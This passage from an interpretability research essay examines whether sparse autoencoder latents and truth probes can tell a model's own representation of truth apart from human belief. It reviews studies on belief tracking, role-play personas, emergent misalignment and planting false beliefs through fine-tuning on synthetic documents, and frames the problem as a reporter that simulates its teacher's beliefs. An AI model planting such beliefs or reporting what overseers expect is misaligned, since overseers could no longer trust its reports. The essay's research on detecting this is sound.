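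One way to spot such accidents is to retrain the autoencoder, changing only its random starting weights. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, did this with a dictionary of 131,000 latents for Llama 3 8B and found that only 30 per cent of the latents were shared between runs. ReLU autoencoders with the usual sparsity penalty were more stable than TopK ones.

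Gerasimov and colleagues trained 96 TopK autoencoders on one layer of GPT-2 and found better agreement between runs. On average, a latent reappeared in about 75 per cent of the other runs. Latents that reappeared in nearly every run were active on an average of 0.44 per cent of tokens, compared with 0.18 per cent for latents that almost never reappeared. The unstable latents also tended to respond to surface details such as word fragments and punctuation.

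The unstable latents did not reappear individually, but together they covered much the same region of activation space in each run. This suggests that the model uses the region and that the autoencoder divides it up arbitrarily. If truth and belief share a plane, one run might produce separate latents for them and another might produce a merged latent with exceptions. Repeated training could then identify the plane but not which direction in it represents truth.

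An autoencoder with good scores still needs this check. In *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders* (2026), training one autoencoder on ten times as much data raised its score for preserving the model's predictions only from 0.951 to 0.957. Such scores do not guarantee reproducible features, according to the paper's subtitle.

### Dictionaries for networks that have learned nothing

Bushnaq's critics replied that dictionaries look much worse on networks with random weights, so latents must reflect something that models learn. Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, using Pythia language models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters. They trained TopK autoencoders on each trained model and on three random versions of it. The first was the model before training. The second and third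 had new random weights drawn to match the average and spread of the trained ones, but the third kept the trained embeddings, the vectors that represent tokens at the input. As a control, they also fed the trained model random noise in place of its embeddings, so that a given word had a different vector each time it appeared.

For each dictionary, a language model described 100 randomly chosen latents, using the texts that activated each one. It then used each description to judge whether marked tokens activated that latent. In the largest Pythia model, the scores for the trained and random versions overlapped, while the control was close to chance. The gap between trained and random versions was wider in the small models, which fits an earlier finding by Bricken and colleagues that such scores separate trained from random single-layer networks.

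Random weights can preserve structure that is already in the text. If the word "bridge" always enters the network as the same vector, it will still produce a recognisable activation after several random layers, and an autoencoder can assign it a latent. Heap and colleagues found that latents for the random networks were mostly active on one or a few tokens. In the trained models, latents in later layers responded to a wider range of tokens, which suggests that they represent more abstract concepts. The researchers conclude only that a high average score is not enough to show that autoencoders learn something from trained models.

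Other comparisons find a clearer difference. Heap and colleagues cite work on chess in which autoencoders extracted far more meaningful structure from trained networks than from random ones. *The Signs Were Always There* (2026) reports a similar control for a method that looks for features in a model's individual dimensions, without an autoencoder. In unsupervised searches, the method found no features in random versions of two models and one incoherent feature in a random version of a third.

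A random network has no beliefs, but a dictionary for it might still contain a latent for the word "myth". Such a latent would be active on many passages about popular mistakes, so researchers could easily mislabel it "false things people believe". When they find a latent like this in a trained model, they can guard against that error by testing it on passages that discuss a myth without identifying it as one.

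### Dictionaries with random parts

Korznikov and colleagues kept the trained language model and randomised parts of the autoencoder instead. In one baseline, they froze the decoder at random values, which fixed every latent's direction, and trained only the encoder. In another, they froze the encoder's directions, which largely determine when each latent is active, and trained the rest. A softer version let each decoder direction move during training but kept its cosine similarity to its random starting point at 0.8 or more. The main experiments used 500 million tokens and dictionaries of 73,728 latents for a middle layer of Gemma-2-2B.

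The headline comparison is between fully trained autoencoders and the better random baselines:

| Test | Fully trained | Random baseline |
|---|---|---|
| Share of variance explained | 0.85 | 0.79 |
| Accuracy of automatic descriptions | 0.90 | 0.87 |
| Accuracy of the best single latent at detecting a concept | 0.72 | 0.69 |
| Success at editing one fact without changing others | 0.72 | 0.73 |

These figures are less damaging than they look, because the softer baseline can learn a lot. A direction with a cosine similarity of 0.8 to its starting point can have 36 per cent of its squared length in a new, learned direction. That is a large change, because a random direction in a space of 2,304 dimensions has almost no overlap with any particular feature.

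Fully fixing a random decoder or encoder made the results clearly worse on some tests. Explained variance fell to 0.58 with the random decoder and 0.60 with the random encoder. The random decoder's editing score was between 0.57 and 0.62, and only about 30 per cent of the random encoder's latents had descriptions with an accuracy above 0.7.

In concept detection, the test closest to finding a truth latent, even a completely random decoder could match a trained one, at 0.70 in one setting. Korznikov and colleagues' explanation is that among tens of thousands of latents, some will line up with any given concept by chance. They present their results as a criticism of the tests, not a verdict on autoencoders. Liu and Deng (2026) offer some evidence on the other side in *What Does a Sparse Autoencoder Feature Do?* They studied latents through their weights, without activations, and found patterns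 across the layers of Gemma-2 and Llama-3.1 which indicate that latents inherit the model's geometry.

Researchers can easily check a supposed truth latent against the baselines. They can train a second dictionary with a random decoder on the same activations, pick its best latent using the same labelled statements, and compare the two latents on new statements. If the random dictionary's latent separates true from false equally well, the original latent's score is not evidence that training found the model's own feature for truth.

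## Whether models represent truth apart from what people believe

An autoencoder can learn separate latents for truth and for human belief only if the language model represents the two separately. The worked examples so far are based on the assumption that it does. Researchers have tested parts of this assumption by giving models stories about mistaken characters, having the models play people from the past, and training them on documents that repeat a falsehood.

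### The wrong milk

Zhu, Zhang and Wang (2024), in *Language Models Represent Beliefs of Self and Others*, gave the small model Mistral-7B short stories. In one, a barista called Noor fills a pitcher with oat milk, and a coworker swaps it for almond milk while Noor isn't looking. The researchers added a statement such as "The milk pitcher contains oat milk" and labelled it twice, as false for an all-knowing observer and true for Noor. In another version, Noor sees the swap, so the two labels agree.

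They trained linear probes on each of the model's attention heads, the components that move information between tokens. Probes on many heads could recover the observer's label. Probes for Noor's label did no better than chance on most heads, but were more than 80 per cent accurate on a group of heads in the middle layers. Some heads carried enough information to sort statements into all four combinations of the two labels.

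Zhu and his colleagues also checked whether the model uses these directions. Mistral-7B answered 95 per cent of questions correctly when the character knew the facts, but only 33 per cent when the character was mistaken. Adding a direction for "true for the character, false for the observer" to the activations raised accuracy to 66 per cent when the character was mistaken and lowered it to 85 per cent when the character knew the facts. Adding the direction from a probe for only the character's belief changed almost nothing, so a probe can find a direction that has little effect on the model's answers.

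Sceptics expect human belief to be at least as easy to read from a model as truth, but in these stories truth was much easier to read. However, the story states what is in the pitcher, while the model has to infer Noor's belief from what Noor saw. With a popular misconception, the model would usually have to work out the truth, while many texts state the belief.

### How a model looks up a belief

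*Language Models Use Lookbacks to Track Beliefs* (Prakash, Shapira and colleagues, 2025) traces how a model determines what a character believes, mainly in Llama-3-70B-Instruct. In the stories it uses, two characters each fill a container with a drink. For example, Bob fills the first with beer, Carla fills the second with coffee, and the model is asked what Carla believes her container holds.

The model seems to work out Carla's belief when the question is asked, rather than storing "Carla believes it is coffee" as a finished fact. It gives each character, container and drink a marker for its order of appearance. At the word "coffee", it stores the markers for Carla and her container together with the marker for "second drink". When the question mentions Carla and her container, the model matches their markers against the stored ones and retrieves "second drink". It then uses that marker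 to fetch the word "coffee". The researchers call each of these retrievals a lookback. If the text says that Bob can see what Carla does, a further lookback adds her actions to what Bob believes.

They tested this by copying activations at the last token from one story into a second story. In the first story, the answer was tea, which was also the first drink mentioned. When they copied an activation from a layer between 34 and 52, the model answered "beer", the first drink in the second story. When they copied one from after layer 56, it answered "tea". The middle layers therefore hold a pointer to the answer, and the later layers hold the answer itself.

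Prakash and colleagues suggest that this arrangement is useful because a model processes a story before it receives the questions about it. The arrangement complicates the search for a belief latent. At most tokens, the activation may contain only the information used to construct a belief, such as "second drink mentioned". If a question about the belief follows, the belief itself may appear only at the token where the model is about to answer.

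### One slot for belief and reality

Steele, Wen and Han (2026), in *Belief-reality separation lives in routing over a shared value slot*, studied texts in which a belief conflicts with a fact, such as "Anna believes the cup is blue. In reality the cup is red." They searched the model's activations for small subspaces that control its answer. If copying the contents of a subspace from a text about a green cup makes the model answer "green", that subspace holds the colour.

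Steele and colleagues found that a subspace trained to control answers about Anna's belief also controlled answers about reality, and that one trained on reality also controlled answers about her belief. In three families of models, the effect was 87 to 95 per cent as strong as on the kind of question used in training. They call this subspace a value slot. It encodes the colour but not whether the colour is a fact or somebody's opinion. Beliefs stated in the text and beliefs the model must infer from what a character saw also largely share the slot.

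The model distinguishes belief from reality at the end of the question, where another subspace, which the researchers call a router, selects which colour the model reads out. To test whether the router itself holds a colour, the researchers replaced its contents with those from a text about a different object in a different colour. If it did, the model would have named that different colour, but it never did. The answer switched every time between the colour Anna believed the object to be and its real colour. There is one router for belief and another for reality, and they lie nearly at right angles. Removing the belief router from the model OLMo-2 cut its accuracy on questions about beliefs from 96 per cent to zero, and removing the reality router had almost the same effect on questions about reality.

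These results come from a few sentence templates, mostly about colours, and from models with 7 or 14 billion parameters. If larger models represent ordinary text in the same way, an autoencoder latent for "blue" would be active on the word "blue" whether the cup is blue or Anna only thinks it is. To distinguish the two cases, researchers would need a second latent for whether the text presents the colour as a fact or as a belief.

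In one version of Qwen2.5, a linear probe on the colour word identified the frame with perfect accuracy in layers 1 to 28, even though the value slot doesn't carry this information. A dictionary could therefore learn the frame if the frame accounts for enough of the variation in the activations.

The sparsity penalty might even help separate truth from belief. As in the earlier example of familiar facts and misconceptions, it favours one latent for each combination, here "blue in fact" and "blue according to somebody", over separate latents for the colour and for whether it is a fact or a belief. These combinations are also what a researcher wants to read. But each value that people can have beliefs about then needs two latents, and a limited dictionary has room for both only if the value is common.

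A latent for the reality router would only indicate what kind of answer a question calls for. It is easier to mistake for a truth latent because it would be active on questions about facts and inactive on questions about opinions.

### Playing Darwin

In these stories the text supplies the mistaken belief, whereas a model learns popular misconceptions during pretraining. Sturgeon, Africa and Black (2026), in *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?*, studied something closer to these misconceptions by having models play people from the past. The 15 personas were ten historical figures, including Darwin, Marie Curie and Thucydides, and five general types, such as a Victorian spiritualist.

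For each persona, a language model wrote 120 statements that the persona would have believed and 120 on similar topics that the persona would have rejected. The statements Darwin would have believed include the claim that a luminiferous aether transmits light waves. All of the statements are false by modern standards, so a difference in scores between the two sets must come from something other than truth.

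The scores came from a linear probe that the researchers had trained on 800 true and 800 false statements from an existing dataset. Without role-play, falsehoods that the personas would have believed, such as theories that educated Victorians took for granted, scored almost the same as falsehoods they would have rejected. In one comparison, the believed falsehoods averaged −1.10 and the rejected ones −0.97, while truths known at the time averaged +0.41.

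Another probe, trained to tell the two lists apart, was right 95 per cent of the time. Its direction had a cosine similarity of −0.003 with the truth direction, so the two were almost exactly at right angles. The model therefore holds some information about what people of a period would have believed, separate from what the truth probe detects. This is the most direct evidence so far that truth and belief are separate features.

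The experiment has two weaknesses. A model wrote the two lists from different instructions, so the second probe may respond to a style, such as that of an old textbook. And because every statement on both lists is false, the truth direction could hardly have helped to separate them, which makes a right angle less surprising. The nearly equal truth scores are stronger evidence.

The researchers then induced the personas in several ways. They described the character in a system prompt (a standing instruction), put 32 questions and answers about the persona's life into the context without giving the name, or fine-tuned the model on 300 answers written in character. Llama 3.3 70B identified itself as the persona every time with the system prompt and 98 per cent of the time with fine-tuning. The table shows how the average truth scores changed in a middle layer of that model.

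| Statements | System prompt | 32 facts in context | Fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|
| True, and accepted at the time | −1.61 | −1.84 | −1.00 |
| False, but believed at the time | −0.91 | −0.50 | −0.07 |
| False, and rejected at the time | −1.88 | −1.38 | −1.67 |

Changing the format of a prompt shifts all the scores, so the differences between rows matter more than the scores themselves. In each column, the scores for the persona's own errors fell least. With the system prompt, they fell 0.97 less than the scores for falsehoods the persona would have rejected. In a later layer, this difference was positive for all 15 personas under both prompting and fine-tuning.

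Part of the effect does not depend on the persona. On Llama, 32 neutral encyclopedia facts produced more than a third of the difference that the persona's own facts produced, and facts about the other personas produced about three quarters of it. On the smaller Qwen 3 8B, only the persona's own facts had a positive effect. The result for fine-tuning also depends on the probe. When the probe was retrained on each fine-tuned model and the scale was set using known true and false statements, the difference in the later layer fell to about zero (−0.03).

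### Deeper training moves the scores further

Sturgeon and colleagues compared fine-tuning with two stronger treatments, character training and emergent misalignment. Character training first trains the model to prefer answers that fit a short description of a persona's voice and worldview, then trains it on self-descriptions written in character. Emergent misalignment occurs when narrow training on harmful material, such as bad medical advice, makes a model misbehave on unrelated subjects.

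They also tested how firmly the models held to false claims. They inserted a claim into the conversation as if the model had said it, replied "Are you sure? Many experts disagree", and recorded whether the model defended it. In a separate test, they asked a question whose answer depended on the claim. In the table, a score change of 1 equals the distance from the average score for false statements to the average score for true ones.

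| Training of Llama 3.3 70B | Change in truth score | Defended when challenged | Used in later reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning on a persona | +0.05 | 14% | 35% |
| Character training | +0.12 | 62% | 70% |
| Emergent misalignment | +0.28 | 56% | 82% |

The rows are not strictly comparable. The score for character training is the difference between the persona's errors and the falsehoods it would have rejected, while the score for emergent misalignment is based on different statements, such as Holocaust denial and praise for dictators. Still, the order of the scores is clear, and the fine-tuned models plainly had little commitment to their personas' errors. In 65 per cent of cases, they defended truths that the persona would have known. They often gave up the errors while still speaking in character.

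This gives considerable support to the optimistic view. A model can state that the aether exists while its activations still represent the claim as false. If training a model to imitate a person usually leaves the truth direction in place, a dictionary for that model could still contain a truth latent. A researcher who read that latent would learn something that the model's answers don't reveal.

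Sceptics can point out that the persona's errors did move, and that more thorough training moved them further. Character training also lowered the scores of modern truths that the persona's era rejected, although only a retrained probe showed this. After the training, Llama denied modern truths 37.5 percentage points more often. Developers use similar methods to give their assistants a character, so this training might shift a model's truth direction toward the opinions of its developers or raters. Nobody has tested this with the historical statements, because developers don't train assistants to hold outdated beliefs, such as that the aether exists.

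Optimists have the stronger case on the narrower question of whether a model can represent truth separately from somebody's belief. But later texts correct the errors used in this study. For example, a model trained on descriptions of the aether has also been trained on explanations that it doesn't exist. No text corrects a mistake that everybody still makes, so the model would have to work out the correction itself.

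### A truth direction that reverses

The truth direction is less stable than the role-play study suggests. In *Linear representations in language models can change dramatically over a conversation*, Lampinen, Li and colleagues (2026) fitted a direction for factual answers in Google's model Gemma 3. When they told the model that it was "opposite day" and showed it a few reversed answers, the answers' scores along that direction reversed too. The direction apparently tracked which answer the model was supposed to give.

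They therefore refitted it with opposite-day prompts included, so that it had to identify the factual answer in both settings. Then they replayed conversations in which a chatbot comes to describe itself as conscious, or as a god who holds views about chakras. Scores for basic science questions stayed roughly the same, but scores for questions about the conversation's topic reversed, so that the factual answers now looked false. Conversations written by another model had about the same effect as Gemma's own, while a science-fiction story clearly presented as a story had much less effect.

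Some of these questions, such as "Do you experience qualia?", are about the speaker. If the model is playing a conscious being, "yes" is the right answer for that character, and the scores may have reversed only because the question's meaning changed. Whether the aether exists does not depend on who is speaking, which could help explain why Sturgeon and colleagues saw so much less movement. But the scores also reversed in the chakra conversation, which was chosen because its answers should be less ambiguous.

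Lampinen and colleagues warn that sparse autoencoders depend on the assumption that a direction keeps its meaning throughout a context. If a truth latent behaves like the direction they studied, it could be inactive on a claim about chakras at the start of a conversation and active on the same claim ten messages later. Someone who had tested the latent only on isolated statements would then mistake the opinion of the role the model is playing for the model's own.

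### Falsehoods planted by documents

The experiments so far tested whether a model with access to the truth, either in the story or from pretraining, kept it separate from what people believe. In *Believe It or Not*, Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025) tried to change what the model treats as true. They wrote detailed descriptions of worlds in which a false claim is true, such as that bakers normally bake cakes at 450°F instead of 350°F. They used a language model to turn each description into 40,000 documents, including news articles and textbook passages, and fine-tuned Llama 3.3 70B on these documents together with ordinary web text.

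The resulting models used the false claim when they wrote code for a smart oven or estimated a bakery's maintenance budget. They usually stuck to it when a second model argued against it over several turns. In a test with Qwen 3 32B, longer reasoning made almost no difference.

The researchers also trained a standard truth probe on unrelated general knowledge and applied it to the planted claims. The probe mostly scored the planted claim as true and the original fact as false, except for the most blatant falsehoods, such as a new law of gravity.

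A persuasive system prompt could also reverse the probe's result, although models often abandoned prompted claims under pressure. Prompts barely moved the errors towards "true" in the role-play study, but the two studies used different kinds of prompts. For each claim, Slocum and colleagues chose the most convincing of 20 prompts that presented it as fact, whereas Sturgeon and colleagues told the model to play someone who believed the claim. In either case, a high score on a truth probe doesn't show how firmly the model holds a claim.

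In a stricter test, the researchers checked whether any single direction could expose the planted falsehoods. They planted 20 false and 20 true claims in a smaller Llama model and added 20 topics they had left alone. They trained probes to separate true from false on 59 of the 60 topics and tested them on the remaining one. The probes caught most of the planted falsehoods but missed the most plausible ones, including every invented event from after the model's training data ended and three of the five falsehoods that contradicted events the model could have read about.

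Slocum and colleagues used a sparse autoencoder to see what one such probe relied on. The probe used latents for true and false, but latents for hypothetical scenarios also counted against a claim, and latents for how normal a text seemed counted in its favour. The synthetic documents contained more words of surprise than ordinary web text. The probe may therefore have classified some falsehoods as false because of the style of the documents the model learned them from, even if the model believed them.

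These results support the possibility that a model shares the beliefs expressed in the texts it was trained on. If the model represents a plausible falsehood the same way it represents a fact, the sparse autoencoder's features won't distinguish the two.

These results also suggest which human errors might be detectable. Suppose every guard's report in the training text says that a green light means nobody has opened the vault door. If alarm logs in the same text record openings under a green light, the claim conflicts with other things the model has learned, and some direction in its activations may reflect that conflict. If nothing in the text contradicts the guards, the model will probably represent their mistake the same way it represents true claims. Models should absorb common misconceptions even more easily than the planted claims, because many planted claims had to displace a correct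 fact learned in pretraining.

### What the labels call true

Every probe in these experiments needed labels, which people either supplied or set the standard for. Sturgeon and colleagues, for instance, defined a falsehood as something false by modern scientific or historical consensus, and left out anything still open to debate. This makes it possible to separate what Darwin believed from what scientists believe now, but not to separate what scientists believe now from what is true, because those two have the same label on every statement in the study.

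A probe trained on such labels can resemble the merged latent in which belief was the larger feature. Suppose a model has a direction for truth with size 1 and, at right angles to it, a direction for what informed people believe with size 2. Researchers train a probe on statements where the two agree, subtracting the average activation for false statements from the average for true ones. The probe's direction is then (1, 2). Statements that are true and believed score 5, and statements that are neither score 0, so a threshold of 2.5 classifies every training statement correctly.

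A truth that nobody believes has the activation (1, 0) and scores 1, so the probe classifies it as false. A mistake that all informed people share has the activation (0, 2) and scores 4, so the probe classifies it as true. The probe is therefore a human simulator, even though it classifies every training statement correctly.

The stories about Noor and Anna do not escape this problem, even though their writers decide what is true. The all-knowing observer of Noor's story believes exactly what a careful human reader would believe, that the pitcher contains almond milk. The character is like the guard at the monitor, who misses something that others could see. The stories do not cover the harder case, which is imitation of a person who has all the evidence and still draws the wrong conclusion.

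In the tests of emergent misalignment, the labels covered moral judgments as well as facts. The instructions for generating true statements specified the "factually correct / morally aligned / good stance". The statement that Hitler was a visionary leader, for example, was labelled false. When the score of such a statement rises, the model may have come to approve of something without any change in what it represents as fact.

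*The Trilemma of Truth in Large Language Models* (Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad, 2026) lists reliance on such labels as one of three flawed assumptions behind truth probes. People can check a map and label "The city of Bissau is in Congo" false, but a model trained on no text about Bissau doesn't represent the statement as either true or false. A probe trained on that label partly learns what the labellers know instead of what the model represents.

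Their remedy is a probe with a third answer, "neither", trained on statements about invented places, drugs and words, and a procedure for returning several answers when its prediction is uncertain. Across 16 models, they found that truth and falsehood are not represented as opposites along a single line, and that "neither" has its own signal. That signal could help with the hard-question test, which needs a way to recognise a missing opinion. The third answer deals with cases where the model has less information than the labellers, but not cases where it has more, because the "true" and "false" labels still come from people.

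### A subspace without labels

Human labels can easily remain in a procedure that looks label-free, as a method from October 2026 shows. In *Isolating a Language Model's Judgment with a Label-Free Subspace*, Jang, Lee and colleagues (2026) asked models whether a proposed answer was correct and varied how the models had to reply. In one version "Yes" meant correct, in another "No" did, and in another they asked whether the answer was incorrect.

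A simple linear readout fitted on the ordinary question did much worse on the negated one. Its AUROC fell from 0.815 to 0.650. AUROC is the probability that the readout ranks a random correct answer above a random incorrect one, so 0.5 is chance.

To repair the readout, they compared activations for the same input under different instructions. The answer being judged is the same in both, so the differences should mostly reflect how the model has to reply. They collected the main directions of these differences in a matrix E and removed them from the readout's direction w:

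w′ = (I − EEᵀ)w

Here I is the identity matrix, which leaves a vector unchanged. Suppose an activation has two coordinates, one for the model's judgement and one for whether it is about to say "Yes". Under the ordinary question, correct answers give (1, 1) and incorrect ones (−1, −1). The readout (1, 1) scores these 2 and −2, which separates them. Under the negated question, correct answers give (1, −1) and incorrect ones (−1, 1), and the same readout scores both 0. For each input, the activations under the two questions differ only in the second coordinate. Removing that coordinate leaves the readout (1, 0), which works for both questions.

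The real method worked nearly as well. On the negated question, it brought the readout's score back to 0.802, close to the 0.805 of a readout fitted directly on that question. On a test of whether one statement follows from another, it raised the score from 0.504 to 0.827.

Finding the subspace required no labels, but the readout w was derived from benchmark labels, which are accepted answers to school mathematics, trivia and similar questions. Removing the subspace eliminates the influence of the reply format, but w keeps everything else learned from the labels, including any tendency to follow informed opinion. The benchmark scores cannot be used to detect such a tendency because they are based on the same kind of labels.

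In one experiment, Jang and colleagues fitted the readout to the model's own yes-or-no answers instead. They then tested it on the negated question, using only inputs for which the model's two answers contradicted each other. The corrected readout still predicted the model's answer to the original question with an AUROC of 0.953, so something in the activations had stayed the same while the model's answer changed.

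This version needs no human answers, but it relies on the model's outputs, which Burns avoided because they may only predict what a person would write. Stability under rewording doesn't rule that out, because a human simulator would be stable too. A person who thinks a proof is correct still thinks so when asked whether it is incorrect.

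## Where human judgement comes back in

When training ends, a dictionary is a long list of numbered directions. People had to decide that latent 31,164,353 stood for the Golden Gate Bridge before they could use it to answer a question. The case for label-free training applies only to the training step, so human beliefs may still enter when people name the latents and choose which one to read as "true".

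### How a latent gets its name

A dictionary with millions of latents is too large to name by hand, so researchers leave most of the naming to language models. *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models* (Paulo, Mallen and colleagues, 2024) describes an open-source pipeline for this. The pipeline runs a model and its autoencoder over 10 million tokens of web text and records where each latent is active. It then asks Llama 3.1 70B for a short description of each latent, based on 40 passages of 32 tokens each with the activating tokens marked.

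A language model then tests the description. In simulation, the oldest test, the model uses the description to predict how active the latent will be at each token. Detection takes less compute, and the model only has to identify which passages activate the latent. In fuzzing, the pipeline marks some tokens in each passage, and the model judges whether those tokens activate the latent. When people rated 81 descriptions, their ratings correlated best with fuzzing scores (0.69), followed by simulation (0.60) and detection (0.59).

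A latent's description depends on which passages the describer sees. Paulo and colleagues found that descriptions based on the strongest activations are precise but miss much of what the latent responds to, while those based on a sample from the whole range can be too broad. Some latents are easier to describe by their effects on the model's output. The text that activated one Gemma 2 9B latent had no simple pattern, but the latent made the model produce words related to reputation.

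### Ulcers in 1980

Doctors believed for decades that stress and stomach acid caused most ulcers, until researchers in the 1980s traced most of them to a bacterium. Suppose someone had run this pipeline in 1980 on a model that had inferred the bacterial cause from case reports. The dictionary has one latent for what the model represents as true and another for what people believe. As in the earlier worked example, both are active on 49 per cent of statements, each is active alone on 1 per cent, and neither is active on the rest. "Stress causes most stomach ulcers" activates only the belief latent.

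The problem can start when the pipeline collects examples. Only 2 per cent of the statements that activate the belief latent are mistakes, so the chance that a sample of 40 contains none is 0.98⁴⁰, or about 45 per cent. If the latent is most active on the things people believe most firmly, a sample of its strongest activations may contain even fewer mistakes.

Suppose the ulcer statement does get into the sample. A describer from 1980, whether a doctor or a language model trained on the textbooks of the time, sees 40 statements that all look correct in the sample for the latent that tracks human beliefs, and names that latent "true statements". The truth latent's sample might include the claim that bacteria cause ulcers, which would look strange to the describer. The describer could then give the truth latent a vaguer and worse name, such as "confident medical and factual claims".

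Even if both latents get the description "true statements", the scores can favour the wrong one. Suppose a scorer has to separate statements that activate a latent from an equal number that do not, and answers by judging whether each statement is true:

| Latent described as "true statements" | Scorer who knows the truth | Scorer who shares people's mistakes |
|---|---|---|
| Truth latent | 100% | 98% |
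| Belief latent | 98% | 100% |

Picking the higher-scoring latent gives the truth latent with the first scorer and the belief latent with the second. The same thing happened with the 30 wrong labels about the SmartVault, except that there the selection happened through the gradient rather than a search through a list.

Current labels allow the same confusion. In June 2026, Anthropic described an autoencoder trained on activations averaged over a whole turn of a conversation. In one conversation, an AI assistant said that 95 was the highest number below 100 without a 9 in it (the answer is 88). When a small Qwen model processed this text, the autoencoder's most active latent seemed to be about incorrect answers in number puzzles. The latent could represent the Qwen model's own judgement that the answer is wrong, or a prediction that a reader would call it wrong. Nobody can tell which from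 this example, because everyone who checks the answer agrees that it is wrong.

### What the scores measure

The two-percentage-point gap between the latents in the table is also small compared with the errors in real scores. *Scoring Explanations Without Reading Them* (Chen, 2026) examined fuzzing tests for 500 latents of GPT-2 small, stored on the public site Neuronpedia. The language models that did the scoring averaged 83.8 per cent accuracy. A rule that ignored the description and answered "yes" whenever the middle token was marked got 97.9 per cent, because the site usually crops passages to put the strongest activation in the middle. Chen had to reconstruct the positions of some marks, but a rule that only counted the marks, and so did not depend on their positions, got 96.9 per cent.

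The descriptions do carry information, even though their published scores are a poor measure of how much. On ordinary text cut at random points, one scorer's predictions correlated at 0.33 with the latents' activity when it was given the right descriptions, and at 0.01 when Chen shuffled them.

A low score is hard to interpret too. *Evaluating SAE interpretability without explanations* (Paulo and Belrose, 2025) points out that the usual procedure doesn't separate the quality of the description from the clarity of the latent. The paper scores latents without descriptions, which helps with comparing dictionaries, but someone who wants an answer about ulcers still has to know which latent to read. For vision models, *Verifying the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (2026) reports that standard measures of interpretability do not correlate with one another.

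### "Don't stop"

These problems matter for the larger claim that models use concepts people would recognise. In 2024, after Anthropic and OpenAI had published their large dictionaries, one participant in an online discussion called them "pretty conclusive evidence" for this claim. Most of the latents were obvious to a human reader, which was unsurprising because a model trained to predict human text is in effect distilled from people. The latent for the Golden Gate Bridge, for example, was related to latents for Alcatraz, San Francisco and tourist destinations.

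Leo Gao, the first author of the GPT-4 autoencoder paper, replied that people greatly overrate how explainable latents are. By his standard, a latent is explainable only if a person could follow a procedure that predicts exactly when it activates. Passages that activate a latent may share a property, but other passages with that property may not activate it.

His example was a neuron in GPT-2 that responded to "don't stop" and "won't stop", though it seemed to respond to the word "stop" in general. If "stop" occurs 1,000 times in a text and 50 of those follow "don't" or "won't", the description "the word stop" covers every activation, so its recall is 100 per cent. But only those 50 occurrences activate the neuron, so its precision is 5 per cent. Gao and colleagues warn that a common scoring method mostly rewards recall, and that the problem gets worse as dictionaries grow and latents become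 more specific.

Gao also said that the examples that activate a latent most strongly are misleading. A latent can have a clear theme in those examples and none in its weaker activations, and some latents activate on seemingly random words within, say, financial news. He proposed a harder test, which replaces each latent's value with the value its description predicts, decodes the result, and measures how well the language model still predicts text. He expected almost every existing autoencoder to do terribly. Gao and colleagues had tried a version that took less compute on GPT-2 small, using word patterns instead of English descriptions. The patterns captured more than pairs of adjacent words could, but that is a weak baseline.

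Later evidence supports Gao's objection but suggests that it applies to some latents much more than others. In *Measuring Sparse Autoencoder Feature Sensitivity*, Tian, Tian and Hu (2025) had a language model read 15 examples for each latent and write ten similar texts, then checked whether the new texts activated the latent. Of the latents tested in a million-latent dictionary for Gemma 2 2B, 1,347 had description scores of at least 0.9, but 82 of these activated on half of the new texts or fewer. The quality of the new texts does not explain this, because people judged 79 per cent of those that failed to activate the latent to be indistinguishable from the originals, compared with 83 per cent for real activating examples.

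Most of the well-described latents passed this half of Gao's test. But Tian and colleagues tested only latents that were fairly common and still responded to short excerpts, which excluded about four fifths of their sample. Sensitivity was also lower on average in wider dictionaries. Cunningham and colleagues had already found that scores fell considerably when they left out the top examples and used only random fragments of text, although their latents still scored higher than the alternatives.

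Gao concluded that the dictionaries were weak evidence either way, and the other participant agreed that the evidence was preliminary. That seems right, especially since Heap and colleagues later found that latents from untrained networks can score about as well as those from trained ones. But even if the other side were completely right, that would not help with finding truth. If models use human concepts because they are distilled from people, they may have picked up human beliefs in the same way, as the sceptics say.

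Gao's two-way test wouldn't catch the ulcer mistake either. In the worked example, the description "true statements" has 98 per cent precision and 98 per cent recall for the belief latent. It fails only on the statements where people are wrong, and a checker in 1980 would not have known which those were.

### Making the teacher right

An essay that treats the vault problem as a problem in logic raises a more general version of this worry. It considers a reporter that translates honestly, meaning that it assigns human words to parts of the predictor and reports whatever those parts contain. The essay argues that honest translation would not be enough, because training would favor the assignment under which the teacher's answers are true.

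In logic, a "model" of a set of sentences is an assignment of meanings to their words that makes every sentence true. The same sentences can have many models. A sentence about a diamond might be true whether "diamond" is assigned to the predictor's representation of diamonds or to its representation of eggs. Gödel's completeness theorem implies that any consistent set of sentences in first-order logic has a model. The teacher's answers therefore have a model if they are consistent, even if some are wrong.

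Suppose the teacher sees four scenes and says "the diamond is there" each time, but in the last scene a screen hides an empty pedestal. The predictor's variable for the diamond has the values yes, yes, yes, no. Its variable for what the camera shows has the values yes, yes, yes, yes. If "the diamond is there" can refer to either variable, matching it to the second makes all four of the teacher's answers true. The reporter then translates each value faithfully and still reports a diamond in the last scene. Astral Codex Ten's *ELK And The Problem Of Truthful AI* similarly argues that an AI trained on answers a teacher marks right or wrong could learn to give the top-voted answer on Quora.

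The theorem allows any assignment, however contrived. Naming the latents in a dictionary leaves much less freedom, because each latent has a fixed direction and its name must fit thousands of passages. Someone who called the egg latent "diamond" would notice the mistake at once. The essay also describes a reporter whose words refer to the predictor's model of a person, but as a less fundamental case, partly because not every predictor models people. Language models do, so this case is the serious one for them, and a belief latent named "true" is an example of it.

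The essay proposes training reporters on interpretability experts' readings and tracking each concept from when it first appears in the predictor's training. It acknowledges that such a reporter would copy the experts' systematic errors. The history of a latent might still help if the model learned to predict what doctors say about ulcers well before it learned what causes them.

People also lack words for some of the distinctions a model makes. In 1763, nobody knew that "jade" covered two minerals, jadeite and nephrite. If a model had a latent for each mineral, even an honest describer from that time would label both latents "jade". The natural language autoencoders that Kantamneni, kitft and colleagues introduced in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* have the same problem because they describe activations in human language.

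### Professors and nurses

*Sparse Feature Circuits* (Marks, Rager and colleagues, 2024) provides the best evidence that people can choose well among latents. In its method, SHIFT, people judge what a latent is about without judging whether any answer is correct.

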